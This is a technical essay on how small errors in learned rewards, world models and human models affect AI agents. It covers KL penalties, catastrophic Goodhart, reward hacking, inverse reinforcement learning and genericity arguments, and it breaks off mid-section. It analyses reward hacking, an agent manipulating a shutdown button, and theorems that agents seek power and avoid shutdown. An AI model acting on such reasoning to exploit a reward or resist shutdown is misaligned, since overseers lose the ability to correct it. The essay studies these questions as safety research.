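Suppose the learned reward is within *e* of the true one for every state and action, an assumption that *Correlated Proxies* (2024) attributes to work on robust decision-making. In a single choice, the learned reward can be *e* too high for the chosen option and *e* too low for the best one, so the regret is at most 2*e*. Over many steps with a discount factor γ, the regret is at most 2*e*/(1 − γ), so performance degrades gracefully as the error grows. With an error of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is 2, compared with a discounted total of 100 for an agent that earns 1 at every step.

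Developers can't check every state, so they usually measure the average error on a set of examples. Suppose a chatbot can give two kinds of answer to a question. Ordinary answers make up 99.9% of the training examples and are worth 1, which the learned reward gets right. The other 0.1% sound impressive but are worth 0, and the learned reward gives them 10. The average error is

0.001 × 10 = 0.01,

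yet a policy that maximises the learned reward always gives the impressive answer. Its regret is 1, the largest possible. A learned reward barely above 1 for those answers would have had the same effect, with an average error of only about 0.001. Carey's sign-error game also combined a large error with a small probability, but there the probability stayed small, whereas here the optimiser turns a rare case into the usual one.

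If the average error is ε and every option makes up at least a fraction *m* of the training examples, the regret from one choice is at most ε/*m*. The regret is no more than the sum of the errors on the chosen option and the best option, and each of those errors has a weight of at least *m* in the average, so their sum can't exceed ε/*m*. If *m* is 0.001, an average error of 0.01 gives a bound of 10, which is too loose to guarantee anything, but an average error of 0.0001 keeps the regret to at most 0.1.

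In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove that in a Markov decision process, a low enough average error guarantees low regret on any given training distribution that covers every state and action. How low the error must be depends on the distribution. At any fixed error, however small, some distributions allow large regret, which the paper calls an *error-regret mismatch*. One threshold would work for all distributions that gave every state-action pair at least some fixed probability, but no training set can provide such a minimum for a language model, because there are far more possible answers than examples.

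### Penalties for leaving the training distribution

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, the usual way to train chatbots on a reward model, developers try to prevent this by penalising the policy for moving away from the base model it started from. The penalty is a constant β times the *KL divergence*, the average logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new probability and its old one. Under this penalty, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β).

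If the base model gives the two kinds of answer in the same proportions as the training examples, the penalty can help a great deal. The policy gives the impressive but worthless answer 89% of the time if β is 1, 8% if β is 2 and 0.6% if β is 5. However, a small average error still allows a very large error on a rare answer. If the worthless answers were one in a million, the same average error of 0.01 would allow a learned reward of 10,000 for them. β would then have to be above about 720 to keep them below half of all answers. With β that large, an ordinary answer worth 1 more than another would gain only 0.14% in relative probability, so training would achieve almost nothing. Fluri and colleagues find that error-regret mismatch can also occur with penalties of this kind.

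Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, identify when the KL penalty fails completely. They write the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of a value above *t* falls more slowly than any exponential as *t* grows. If the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model.

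The proof raises the probability of rewards above a threshold *t* to *c*/*t*, for some constant *c*. Suppose the base model's reward exceeds *t* with probability 1/*t*³ for every *t* above 1, and let *c* be 10. The average learned reward then rises by about 15 at each threshold in the table.

| Threshold *t* | Old probability of exceeding it | New probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 |
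| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 |

If the learned reward is light-tailed, a policy cannot raise its average reward much while keeping a small KL divergence from the base model. For example, if the base model's rewards follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 15 takes a KL divergence of at least 112.5, and a divergence of 0.0003 can raise it by at most 0.025. If the true utility V is light-tailed, a KL divergence near zero also keeps its average near the base model's. So when V is light-tailed but the error in the learned reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an enormous learned reward that consists entirely of error. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

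They add that these policies are one family among many that score well, and that training may not find them. Training might instead increase both the reward and the KL divergence, which could also raise the true utility.

If V and X are light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit, then the average true utility grows without limit as β goes to zero. For example, if V and X are normally distributed with variances 1 and 4, the optimal policy raises the average of V by 1/β and the average of X by 4/β, so a fifth of the gain in learned reward is a gain in true utility.

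Independence between the error and the true utility matters as much as the tails. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the true utility V follows a standard bell curve, and the error X is zero unless V lies between −1 and 1, where X has a variance of 4. The error averages zero at every level of quality. But if only answers that score at least 6 are accepted, about one answer in 800 passes because it is mediocre and has a large error, while only one in a billion passes because it is excellent. Kwa and colleagues say that the average true utility of accepted answers tends to 0 as the threshold rises. The limit seems to be 1, because high thresholds select for the best of the mediocre answers. Either way, the average doesn't grow without limit, as it would under independence.

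Kwa and colleagues tested whether real rewards are heavy-tailed on two open reward models. The larger, with 7 billion parameters, gave scores that roughly followed a bell curve on 16,000 answers from a chatbot. A search for inputs with extreme scores found little to exploit. Producing the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35. Light-tailed rewards suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed, and the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. Kwa and colleagues also think the errors aren't independent in practice, because experiments in 2023 by Gao and others found that too much optimisation lowers true quality, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent.

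A bounded reward also prevents the catastrophic case, but it can fail to reflect outcomes that matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards, which would have no reason to care about huge gains or losses.

Another option is to measure distance with the *chi-squared divergence*, which adds up, over all answers, the squared change in probability divided by the old probability. For the two policies in the table it is about 100,000 and 100 million, so it grows where the KL divergence shrinks. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy with a chi-squared divergence of *D* can shift the average error by at most √*D* times the error's standard deviation under the base model. Capping this divergence therefore limits the effect of even heavy-tailed errors, as long as their variance is finite and not too large.

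### Proxies that never reverse a preference

A stricter requirement for a learned reward is that switching to a policy that does better under it should never give a worse result under the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and *unhackable* otherwise. Two rewards can therefore be unhackable even if one ranks two policies as equal and the other does not.

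Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If the true reward is 1 for each room and the proxy reward is 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen, the pair of rewards is unhackable. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone then earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms, even though those two are worth more together.

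This works only because the robot must either clean a room or not. Suppose it can also choose at random. Cleaning the attic with probability 0.01 and doing nothing else scores 0.01 on the first proxy, while cleaning the kitchen for certain scores 0. The first policy scores higher on the proxy, even though its true reward is 0.01 and the second policy's is 1.

Theorem 1 generalises this. If the set of policies contains an open set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the same order or one of them ranks all policies as equal, as a constant reward does. (The paper's abstract mentions only the constant reward.) The proof treats a policy's value as the sum, over states and actions, of the reward times the discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state. Each reward therefore defines a direction in the space of discounted visit counts. If two rewards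 point in different directions, some small change to the policy raises its value under one and lowers it under the other, and an open set of policies leaves room for that change.

The claim that a proxy is unhackable over all stochastic policies is knife-edge, because almost any small change to a reward that ranks policies correctly makes it hackable. The same is true if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic, because those sets also contain open sets.

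The loss can still be small. If the proxy is within *e* of the true reward everywhere, switching to a policy with a higher proxy value lowers the true value by at most 2*e*/(1 − γ), the same bound as for regret. But the same small error can reverse the ranking of two policies. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of unhackability is strict and suggest counting a reversal only if the true values differ by more than some tolerance. *Correlated Proxies* also calls the definition too restrictive.

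Theorem 2 states that, for any true reward on a finite set of policies, there is an unhackable proxy that doesn't give every policy the same value and doesn't rank the policies as the true reward does. Only some of these proxies stay unhackable when the true values are slightly off. In the cleaning example without random choices, the proxy that omits the kitchen is at a knife edge. If the kitchen is really worth 1.001 instead of 1, the proxy is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the kitchen. Suppose instead that the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, with the kitchen worth the most, and the proxy gives 1 for each. The pair is unhackable because any two rooms are worth more than any single room. It stays unhackable as long as each true value is off by less than 1/6, since the two least valuable rooms are worth 2.5 together and the kitchen is worth 2. If the kitchen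 were worth 3, the proxy would wrongly rank cleaning the other two rooms above cleaning the kitchen.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that using a reward to specify a narrow task always risks behaviour that goes against people's broader values. They recommend limiting the available policies or the amount of optimisation, and checking a learned policy before deploying it. They also caution that a hackable reward won't necessarily be hacked.

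### A correct reward in a slightly wrong world

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) confirms Theorem 1 with a new proof and corrects Theorem 2. The original Theorem 2 required only that two policies have different visit counts. But if there are exactly two policies, any two rewards that each rank one policy above the other either agree or directly conflict, so the proxy in the theorem doesn't exist. The corrected version requires that the visit counts don't all lie on one line.

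The 2026 paper also considers an agent that has exactly the right reward but plans with a slightly wrong *world model*, a learned prediction of what its actions will do. The error, δ, is the largest total variation distance between the true and predicted distributions of the next state. This distance is the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. If the set of policies contains an open set, any two world models that rank policies differently, neither of which ranks all policies as equal, will order some pair of policies in opposite ways. When the set of policies is finite, a harmless alternative is guaranteed to exist for rewards but not, in general, for world models.

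The paper then carries out, for world models, the kind of relaxation that Skalse and colleagues had proposed. It asks when two models can never disagree about a pair of policies by more than ε in both directions. With rewards between 0 and 1, the answer is when 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps over which the agent plans, is at most

H = ½ × (1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)).

With δ at 0.01 and a tolerance of 1, this "safe horizon" is 11 steps. Reducing δ to 0.0001 extends it only to 101 steps.

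An example with two states shows that the bound is tight. The agent gets a reward of 1 per step in a good state. The safe action keeps it there, and the risky one has a 1% chance of sending it permanently to a state with no reward. The world model swaps the two actions, so the agent always takes the risky one. Over 11 steps, its expected total reward is about 10.5, compared with 11 for the safe action. Over 100 steps, it is about 63, compared with 100. For any fixed horizon, the loss goes to zero as δ does, but no δ above zero keeps the loss small at every horizon.

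### Inferring a reward from behaviour

A learner can also infer a person's reward from their behaviour, which is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. This requires a model of how the reward leads to the behaviour. The usual model is that the person is noisily rational, or *Boltzmann-rational*, and takes better actions with higher probability. People don't quite behave like that, so the question is how a small error in this model affects the inferred reward.

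Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give a negative and a positive result. For the negative result, they measure the KL divergence between the assumed and actual behaviour, taking the worst case over states and rewards. For any positive divergence, any assumed model and any data set with continuous actions, there is a human whose behaviour is within that divergence of the model but whose reward is far from the one inferred.

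In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines whether low or high numbers are better. If the person picks 0.9, a learner that assumes noisy rationality infers that θ is close to 1. But the person may have a θ below 0.001, and so prefer low numbers, yet be a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number within a tiny interval around 0.9. If the interval is a trillionth wide, the person picks from it less than once in a thousand times, and the KL divergence between their behavior and the model is only about 0.01.

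This failure requires the habit to coincide exactly with the observed data, and Hong and colleagues consider it unlikely in practice. They rule it out by assuming that both the real and assumed behaviour are *strongly log-concave* in the reward's parameters. Roughly, once increasing a parameter has made an action less likely, increasing it further can't make the action more likely again. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most 2/*c* times the KL divergence, where *c* measures how strong the concavity is. The divergence is now an average over the states the person visits. If *c* is 1 and the divergence is 0.01, the typical error is at most about 0.14. Reducing that limit tenfold requires a hundredth of the divergence.

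In experiments by Hong and colleagues, the inferred reward got steadily better as the model of the human improved, which fits the optimistic answer. They simulated people who underestimated randomness or cared too little about the future, and collected demonstrations from 10 people playing a spacecraft-landing game. However, each task had only one unknown parameter, such as the position of the landing pad, and they assume that the correct model would identify the reward uniquely. Their bound also covers error in the reward's parameters, not regret. They point out that some environments amplify small errors in a reward, so no bound on performance is possible without knowing where the agent will use it.

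### When almost any reward is possible

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, drop the restriction to a few parameters. They compare rewards using a distance called STARC, which removes differences that don't affect how the rewards rank policies, rescales both rewards to the same size and then compares them. The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. They reject the ordinary (Euclidean) distance because doubling a reward moves it a long way without changing the ranking, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank policies in opposite orders.

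By this measure, an arbitrarily small error in the assumed discount factor can lead to an error of at least 0.5 in the reward. The reason is an operation called *potential shaping*. If one gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*) and adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′, an agent with discount factor γ behaves exactly as before. Suppose a learner assumes that γ is 0.99, but the person's discount factor is really 0.98. The learner can't tell its inferred reward from one with 0.99Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) added. For the person, this addition is equivalent to a bonus of

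0.99Φ(*s*′) − 0.98Φ(*s*′) = 0.01Φ(*s*′)

for entering *s*′. If Φ is 1,000 in one room and 0 elsewhere, the learner may infer that the person wants to enter that room ten times as much as something worth 1. If the discount factors differed by only 0.0001, a Φ of 100,000 would have the same effect.

Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for arbitrarily small errors in the assumed effects of actions, and another for errors in the observed behaviour. For example, someone who noisily prefers tea to coffee by 0.001 chooses tea 50.025% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.975% of the time. Any realistic sample of choices could fail to distinguish them, yet the STARC distance between their rewards is 1. But any error in the assumed level of noise is harmless, because it only rescales the reward. Skalse and Abate had already proved this in *Misspecification in Inverse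 Reinforcement Learning* (2022), where they classed rewards only as equivalent or not. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) brings the different kinds of error into a single framework.

The choice of distance explains part of the contrast with Hong and colleagues. Serving coffee to the tea drinker above is a complete reversal by the STARC measure, but the loss is only 0.001. A wrong discount factor also causes less error if the learner knows that every reward lies between −1 and 1. Two rewards can then differ by at most 2 at any step, so in the example with the room, Φ can be at most about 2 and the false bonus at most 0.02. That is small, but it could still reverse the ranking if the person's real preferences were weaker than that.

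Skalse and Abate likewise suggest restricting the set of possible rewards, and note that the true reward must then be in the set. They also describe a probabilistic version of their analysis, in which the true reward comes from a known distribution. If a method tolerates a given error on a set of rewards whose total probability is 99%, and the learner searches only within that set, then the inferred reward will be close to the true one with a probability of at least 99%. Their negative results concern the worst case, so a method that fails their test could still work for most rewards that people have.

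## When is "this almost never happens" a good reason to ignore a case?

Some failures in inferring rewards require a coincidence, such as a person whose habits match the observed data exactly. A theorist can try to set such cases aside by proving that a result is *generic*, meaning true of nearly all cases in a stated space. "Nearly all" has two senses. In the topological sense, the cases where the result is true contain an open dense set, or a countable intersection of such sets. In the measure sense, the exceptions have measure zero.

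### Typical in one sense, rare in the other

A property can be generic in the topological sense and still be unlikely. Suppose we list the fractions between 0 and 1 in some order and put an open interval of length 0.005 around the first, one of length 0.0025 around the second, and so on, halving the length each time. The lengths add up to 0.01. The union of the intervals is open, and it is dense because it contains every fraction between 0 and 1. A property that holds exactly on this union is therefore generic, but a number picked uniformly at random between 0 and 1 has at most a 1% chance of having it.

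The topological and measure-theoretic senses of "almost never" can disagree completely. If we repeat the construction with total lengths of 0.001, 0.0001 and so on, the numbers that lie in every one of these sets form a countable intersection of open dense sets, but they have measure zero.

The measure sense concerns how often a draw from a smooth distribution lands on a case, and the topological sense concerns whether small changes can reach a case from anywhere. Suppose the numbers in the intervals were unsafe settings of a machine. An engineer who picked a setting at random would be safe at least 99% of the time, but an adversary who could nudge the setting, however slightly, could always make it unsafe. So "almost never" is more reassuring when the variation is random noise than when an opponent or an optimiser is causing it.

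### The same property in two spaces

A dispute in auction theory shows how much the answer depends on the space of cases being considered. Bidders know what an item is worth to them and the seller doesn't, so bidders normally keep some of the gain. In 1988 the economists Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed that a seller can often take all of it using side bets.

Suppose each of two bidders values an item at either 1 or 2, and thinks there is an 80% chance that the other's value is the same as their own. The seller gives the item to the highest bidder and charges the value that bidder reported. Someone with a value of 2 would like to report 1 and save up to 1. To prevent this, the seller makes anyone who reports 1 accept a bet that pays them 1 if the other bidder also reports 1 and costs them 4 if the other reports 2. To a bidder whose value really is 1, the bet is worth

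0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0,

and to one whose value is 2 it is worth

0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 4 = −3.

Nobody gains by lying, and the seller takes the whole surplus.

The scheme fails if a bidder's beliefs about the other bidder don't depend on their own value. More generally, as *The Generic Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction* (Gizatulina and Hellwig, 2017) explains, it fails if the beliefs of one of a bidder's types are a weighted average of the beliefs of that bidder's other types. With two types per bidder, this happens only if two ratios of probabilities are exactly equal, so full extraction is generic among such models. Crémer and McLean proved the general version for any fixed finite number of types.

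Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, object to fixing the number of types per bidder. They argue that if a seller could believe either of two models, the seller could also believe a mixture of the two. But a mixture of two models with two types per bidder has four types per bidder, so it lies outside Crémer and McLean's space. Heifetz and Neeman use a space that contains all such mixtures, and in that space full surplus extraction is almost never possible, whereas in Crémer and McLean's it almost always is.

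Their argument starts from the fact that full extraction is possible only if a bidder's beliefs about the others reveal the bidder's own value. A mixture of priors has this property only if every part of it does. If the example above gets a weight of 0.999 and the remaining 0.001 goes to a model in which every bidder thinks the other is equally likely to have either value, the seller can no longer extract everything. The priors that allow full extraction therefore lie in a *face* of the space of priors. An edge of a triangle is a face in this sense, because mixing a point on the edge with a point off it always gives a point off the edge.

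A space with infinitely many dimensions has no uniform measure of volume, so Heifetz and Neeman use a substitute for measure zero called *shyness*. To prove that a set is shy, it is enough to find one line that meets every shifted copy of the set in zero length. Their line passes through a prior in the face and one outside it, and it meets any shifted copy of the face in at most one point.

Chen and Xiong (2013), in *Genericity and Robustness of Full Surplus Extraction*, reply that the priors allowing full extraction are topologically generic even without a limit on the number of types. Both results can be true of the same priors, just as a set of real numbers can be topologically generic and have measure zero. Gizatulina and Hellwig prove that extraction is generic for a range of topologies, but warn that such results are "highly sensitive" to the choice of topology. They say that Chen and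 Xiong's proof relies on a topology in which models with finitely many types come arbitrarily close to every model. Hellman and Samet's finding that common priors are exceptional similarly depended on holding the agents' information fixed.

We can't tell from any of these verdicts how much the seller loses. In the mixture with weights of 0.999 and 0.001, the bidders know which of the two models they are in, so the seller can ask them, then use the bets in the original model and run an ordinary auction in the other. The expected loss is then at most 0.002, so the seller can take nearly everything, though not everything. Heifetz and Neeman conjecture that for small ε, neither the priors that let a seller take a share of at least 1 − ε nor the priors that don't are shy. If so, neither outcome would be exceptional.

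Gizatulina and Hellwig call full extraction generic, but they agree with Heifetz and Neeman that it is unlikely in the real world. They think a seller will seldom know the bidders' beliefs precisely enough. The size of the bets is another obstacle. If bidders with a value of 2 thought the other bidder had a 50.1% chance of having a value of 2, and bidders with a value of 1 thought the chance was 49.9%, full extraction would still be possible in theory. But the bet would have to pay or cost about 250, for an item worth at most 2.

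*Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon, 2018) studies a seller who knows only that each type's beliefs lie in some set. In the example, suppose bidders with a value of 1 put the chance that the other has a value of 2 between 15% and 25%, while bidders with a value of 2 put it between 75% and 85%. A bet that wins 0.5 or loses 1.5 still deters lying, and the seller gives away at most 0.2 to a bidder who reports 1. If the two ranges overlapped, no bet could separate bidders who had different values but the same belief. For a seller, the width of these ranges matters far more than whether extraction is generic.

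### Near misses can be common

A case with probability zero can have neighbours that are common and nearly as bad. Methods that infer causes from data usually assume *faithfulness*, which means that variables look independent only when the causal structure makes them so, and never because separate effects happen to cancel out. Suppose exercise directly lowers weight by 0.3 per unit, but also raises appetite by 0.5, and each unit of appetite raises weight by 0.6. The total effect is

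−0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0,

so exercise and weight look unrelated. Exact cancellation requires an equality among three numbers, so it has measure zero, which is the usual justification for assuming faithfulness.

But researchers have limited data, and with 400 people they can't reliably distinguish a correlation below about 0.1 from zero. If each of the three effects is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, the total effect lies within 0.1 of zero about 10% of the time. Researchers also have to check every pair of variables, both alone and with every possible subset of the others held fixed. That makes 6 quantities for 3 variables and 11,520 for 10. If each of the 6 quantities had an independent 10% chance of being that close to zero, at least one would be 47% of the time. The real chances aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide.

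Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013) found in *Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference* that near violations of faithfulness can take up a surprisingly large part of the space, and concluded that this fundamentally limits a standard method called the PC algorithm. Each exact violation is a thin surface, but a layer around the surface has volume, and the layers around many surfaces can fill most of the space.

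The same arithmetic applies to a shutdown button. An agent that maximises expected utility will almost never find a manipulation that leaves its expected utility exactly unchanged. But suppose it has 500 ways to influence the button, and each has an independent 1% chance of lowering its expected utility by less than 0.01. The probability that at least one does so is 99.3%, and one may be enough to defeat a slightly wrong correction term.

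### There may be no stable model nearby

If a model is knife-edge, we might hope to replace it with a structurally stable one close by. Peixoto's theorem makes this possible for the flows on surfaces that he studied, and Smale had hoped that stable systems would be typical in higher dimensions too. In 1966, his paper *Structurally Stable Systems Are Not Dense* gave a counterexample. Small enough changes to the system in his example never make it stable, so a whole region of the space of systems contains no stable system. Mathematicians later found such regions in three dimensions.

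A simple analogy is to label each number "fraction" or "not a fraction". Every interval contains both kinds, so no number keeps its label under all small changes. But whether a number is greater than 0.5 stays the same under small enough changes, unless the number is exactly 0.5. Similarly, if a theorist's model lies in one of Smale's regions, neither it nor any nearby model keeps every feature of its behaviour under all small changes. The theorist has to settle for a weaker conclusion that does survive them, such as a bound on an average.

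Smale showed that such regions exist, but not how much of the space they cover or whether models of AI agents fall in them.

### Ties that have a cause

Measure-zero arguments assume that the case comes from something like a smooth random draw, but many exact ties have a cause. If a company's rule splits a budget equally between two teams, the budgets tie every year. Two players with the same role and payoffs are in exactly symmetric positions. Copies of a program match exactly, so they can cooperate by comparing their source code.

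Thornley's shutdown proposal relies on a tie of this kind. His agents have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. Length is counted in steps, so many trajectories have exactly the same length. If a designer measured length in exact seconds instead, two trajectories would almost never have the same length, and the agent would have almost no preferences left.

Optimisation can also drive a system towards a tie. Suppose 3,000 drivers choose between two roads. Road A takes 10 minutes plus 1 minute for every 100 cars on it, and road B takes 20 minutes plus 1 minute for every 100 cars. If drivers keep switching to the faster road, they settle with 2,000 on A and 1,000 on B. Both roads then take exactly 30 minutes, a tie that a randomly chosen split would almost never produce.

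Designers can end up on an edge in the same way. In the first shutdown example, the agent left the button alone if its payoff for shutting down was between 91 and 101. If the designers had a reason to keep that payoff low, they might choose 91, the lowest value that works, which leaves no margin. Training that stops as soon as an agent accepts shutdown could also leave it barely inside the safe region.

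*Singular learning theory*, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how learning can favour exceptional points. Consider a model with two parameters, *a* and *b*, that predicts *abx* for an input *x*, when the correct output is always 0. Any setting with *a* = 0 or *b* = 0 is perfect, so the perfect settings form two crossing lines. Compare it with a model that is perfect only when both parameters are 0. Let the errors of the two models be *a*²*b*² and *a*² + *b*², and pick both parameters at random between −1 and 1. The perfect settings have measure zero in both models, but the share of settings with an error below 0.0001 is

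- 5.6% for the model with crossing lines, and
- 0.008% for the model with a single perfect point.

As the tolerated error goes to zero, this share shrinks in proportion to the error raised to some power, ignoring logarithms. The theory calls this power the *learning coefficient*. It is ½ for the crossing lines and 1 for the single point. In an ordinary statistical model the coefficient is half the number of parameters, but in singular models, which include neural networks, it can be much lower. Watanabe showed that a Bayesian learner with *n* data points in effect penalises a region by its coefficient times log *n*. With 10,000 data points, the learner favours a region with a coefficient of ½ over an equally accurate region with a coefficient of 1 by a factor of about 100.

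A learner can thus be much more likely to end up near one set of measure zero than near another. These results concern Bayesian learning, and it is unclear how closely they describe networks trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that reduces the error fastest. But they show that the exact solutions having measure zero is no reason to think that learning won't end up near one.

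### What "most reward functions" means

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) proves that most reward functions make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open, for instance by avoiding shutdown. Many people have read this as evidence that AI systems will probably seek power, so it matters what "most" means.

The model is a Markov decision process with a reward for each state. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which is a single state it can never leave, or enter a room with 99 other states and settle in any of them. For any 100 different rewards, the highest one falls on shutdown in 1% of the possible ways to assign them to the states. A patient agent settles wherever the reward is highest, so it avoids shutdown in the other 99%.

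The theorem generalises this count. It applies when the futures available after one option include a relabelled copy of the futures available after another. Then, for any reward function or probability distribution over reward functions, at least as many of its relabelled versions favour the first option as favour the second. Turner and colleagues call an option with more futures more *powerful*, meaning that an agent can achieve more from there on average across the reward functions it might have.

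The theorem assumes an exact symmetry. If the agent had a one-in-a-thousand chance of slipping out of any state in the room, while shutdown remained permanent, no relabelling would exactly swap a room state with shutdown. That hardly affects this example, because an agent that slipped could go straight back, so the count for a given list of rewards would stay at 99% if the chance of slipping were small enough. The weak point is the step from a count to a probability, because the theorem doesn't imply that all the relabelled reward functions are equally likely.

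Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, shows how much the count depends on how a modeller divides the world into states. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, in which it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 9,900 states and the room still has 99, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 99% of the orders. By the same reasoning, most agents would now retire there, so changing the state space has reversed the conclusion, as it did with the auctions. Designers could then easily solve the problem by building a Dreamland, unless any sensible agent would value all those states alike, in which case counting states was a poor guide to begin with.

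Thorstad's main objection is what he calls the "motivational inertness" of relabelling an agent's rewards. An agent acts on the rewards it has, so knowing how it would act if they were shuffled tells us little about it. Supporters of the argument could reply that an agent that accepts shutdown is lucky, because slightly different training would have given it different values. Thorstad answers with the example of a man who can help an old lady cross the street or rob her, and who values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he avoided being one by luck. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would greatly increase the number of relabellings that favour crime, but he would be no more likely to commit a crime.

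Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar had offered a partial answer in *Power-Seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents* (2023). They assume that training leaves an agent with one of the goals consistent with its training rewards. Under further simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. In the example, training might determine the rewards of 20 states in the room but not those of the other 79 states or of shutdown. If the undetermined rewards could be in any order, shutdown would still rarely be the best option.

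This deals with the complaint that the theorem ignores training, but it still treats the goals that training leaves open as if they were drawn roughly at random. Thorstad instead expects a capable agent to generalise from what it has learned and conclude that shutting down is better than harming people. He also cites evidence that language models understand morality well, though understanding morality doesn't guarantee acting on it. Counting reward functions can't show how trained networks extend their goals to new situations, so that question needs experiments.

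In a 2022 sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power*, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli drop the assumption that agents are optimal. They count over the settings that determine an agent's target, which raises the same question of which settings are likely.

Even with a probability, the argument would have a gap. Thorstad notes that an agent that seeks power in this technical sense could want to save whales, and that it could value options without valuing them enough to disempower humanity. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might even close off options, because it leaves fewer agents to interact with.

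### The size of the safe set

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025), a preprint, gives five arguments that safe AI through machine learning is impossible. One is that the set of safe policies has measure zero. Theorem 5.1 concerns ReLU networks, a common kind of neural network. It counts a network as robustly safe if its *safety margin*, the distance between its inputs and the boundary where its behaviour changes, is at least ε. According to the proof sketch, a small change to the parameters can always make a safe network unsafe, so the safe set "has no interior and thus has measure zero".

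That inference is invalid. The numbers outside the intervals around the fractions have no interior either, and they make up at least 99% of the numbers between 0 and 1. The premise is also false, because the safety margin is a continuous function of the parameters, according to the preprint's own full proof. Suppose ε is 0.01 and a network has a margin of 0.02. Any small enough change to the parameters leaves the margin above 0.01, so all nearby networks are safe. If one network has a margin above ε, the safe set contains a small ball around it and has positive measure.

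Yao also sampled 50,000 random linear policies and found that 0.372% had a hazard probability below 0.01. He presents this as support for the theorem, but a random sample would almost surely contain no members of a set of measure zero, and about 186 policies in this sample met the threshold. At that rate, finding a safe policy by random sampling would take about 270 attempts on average. Large networks could be far harder to search, but showing that would require separate evidence.

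An appendix tries to extend the result to small error rates by arguing that if the perfectly safe policies have measure zero, so do those with an error of at most ε. The proof treats the policies with an error of at most ε as a subset of those with some smaller maximum error, but they are a superset. For example, if a policy is a number *x* between 0 and 1 and its error is the distance from *x* to 0.5, only one policy is perfect, but 2% of all policies have an error of at most 0.01.

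Under Theorem 5.2, training almost never reaches the safe set. The theorem assumes that the set is very thin (in the simplest case, with at least two dimensions fewer than the space) and that almost every training path avoids sets that thin. But engineers aim training at a target. If a network had two parameters and an error of *x*² + *y*², the only perfect setting would be a single point, which is thin enough for the theorem, yet gradient descent with a suitable step size approaches it from every starting position. If each step halves the distance, ten steps reduce it about a thousandfold. Training may never land exactly on that point, but it will enter any region around it.

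In the version of the argument for a finite number of behaviours, Yao assumes that exactly one function from *m* yes-or-no inputs to a yes-or-no output is safe. There are 2^(2^*m*) such functions, so the safe one is 1 in 65,536 when *m* is 4 and about 1 in 10³⁰⁸ when *m* is 10. But every other function is just as rare, including the one that checks whether a ten-digit binary number is even, which a programmer can write in one line.

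## Should every alignment theorem be tested for stability?

Theorists often publish an alignment theorem and a critic later works out how much error it tolerates, as Carey did for utility indifference and Neth did for the off-switch game. A stricter policy, for which the main argument is more than a century old, would expect every author to state what happens to the conclusion when each premise is slightly wrong.

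### Duhem's demand

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that a mathematical deduction is of no use to a physicist until someone proves that its conclusion stays approximately true when its premises are only approximately true. According to Fletcher, Duhem started from the imprecision of measurement. If a thermometer accurate to 0.2°C reads 10°C, the temperature could be any of infinitely many values, such as 9.99°C or 10.01°C. A theory gives a usable prediction only if all these values lead to results that an experimenter could not tell apart.

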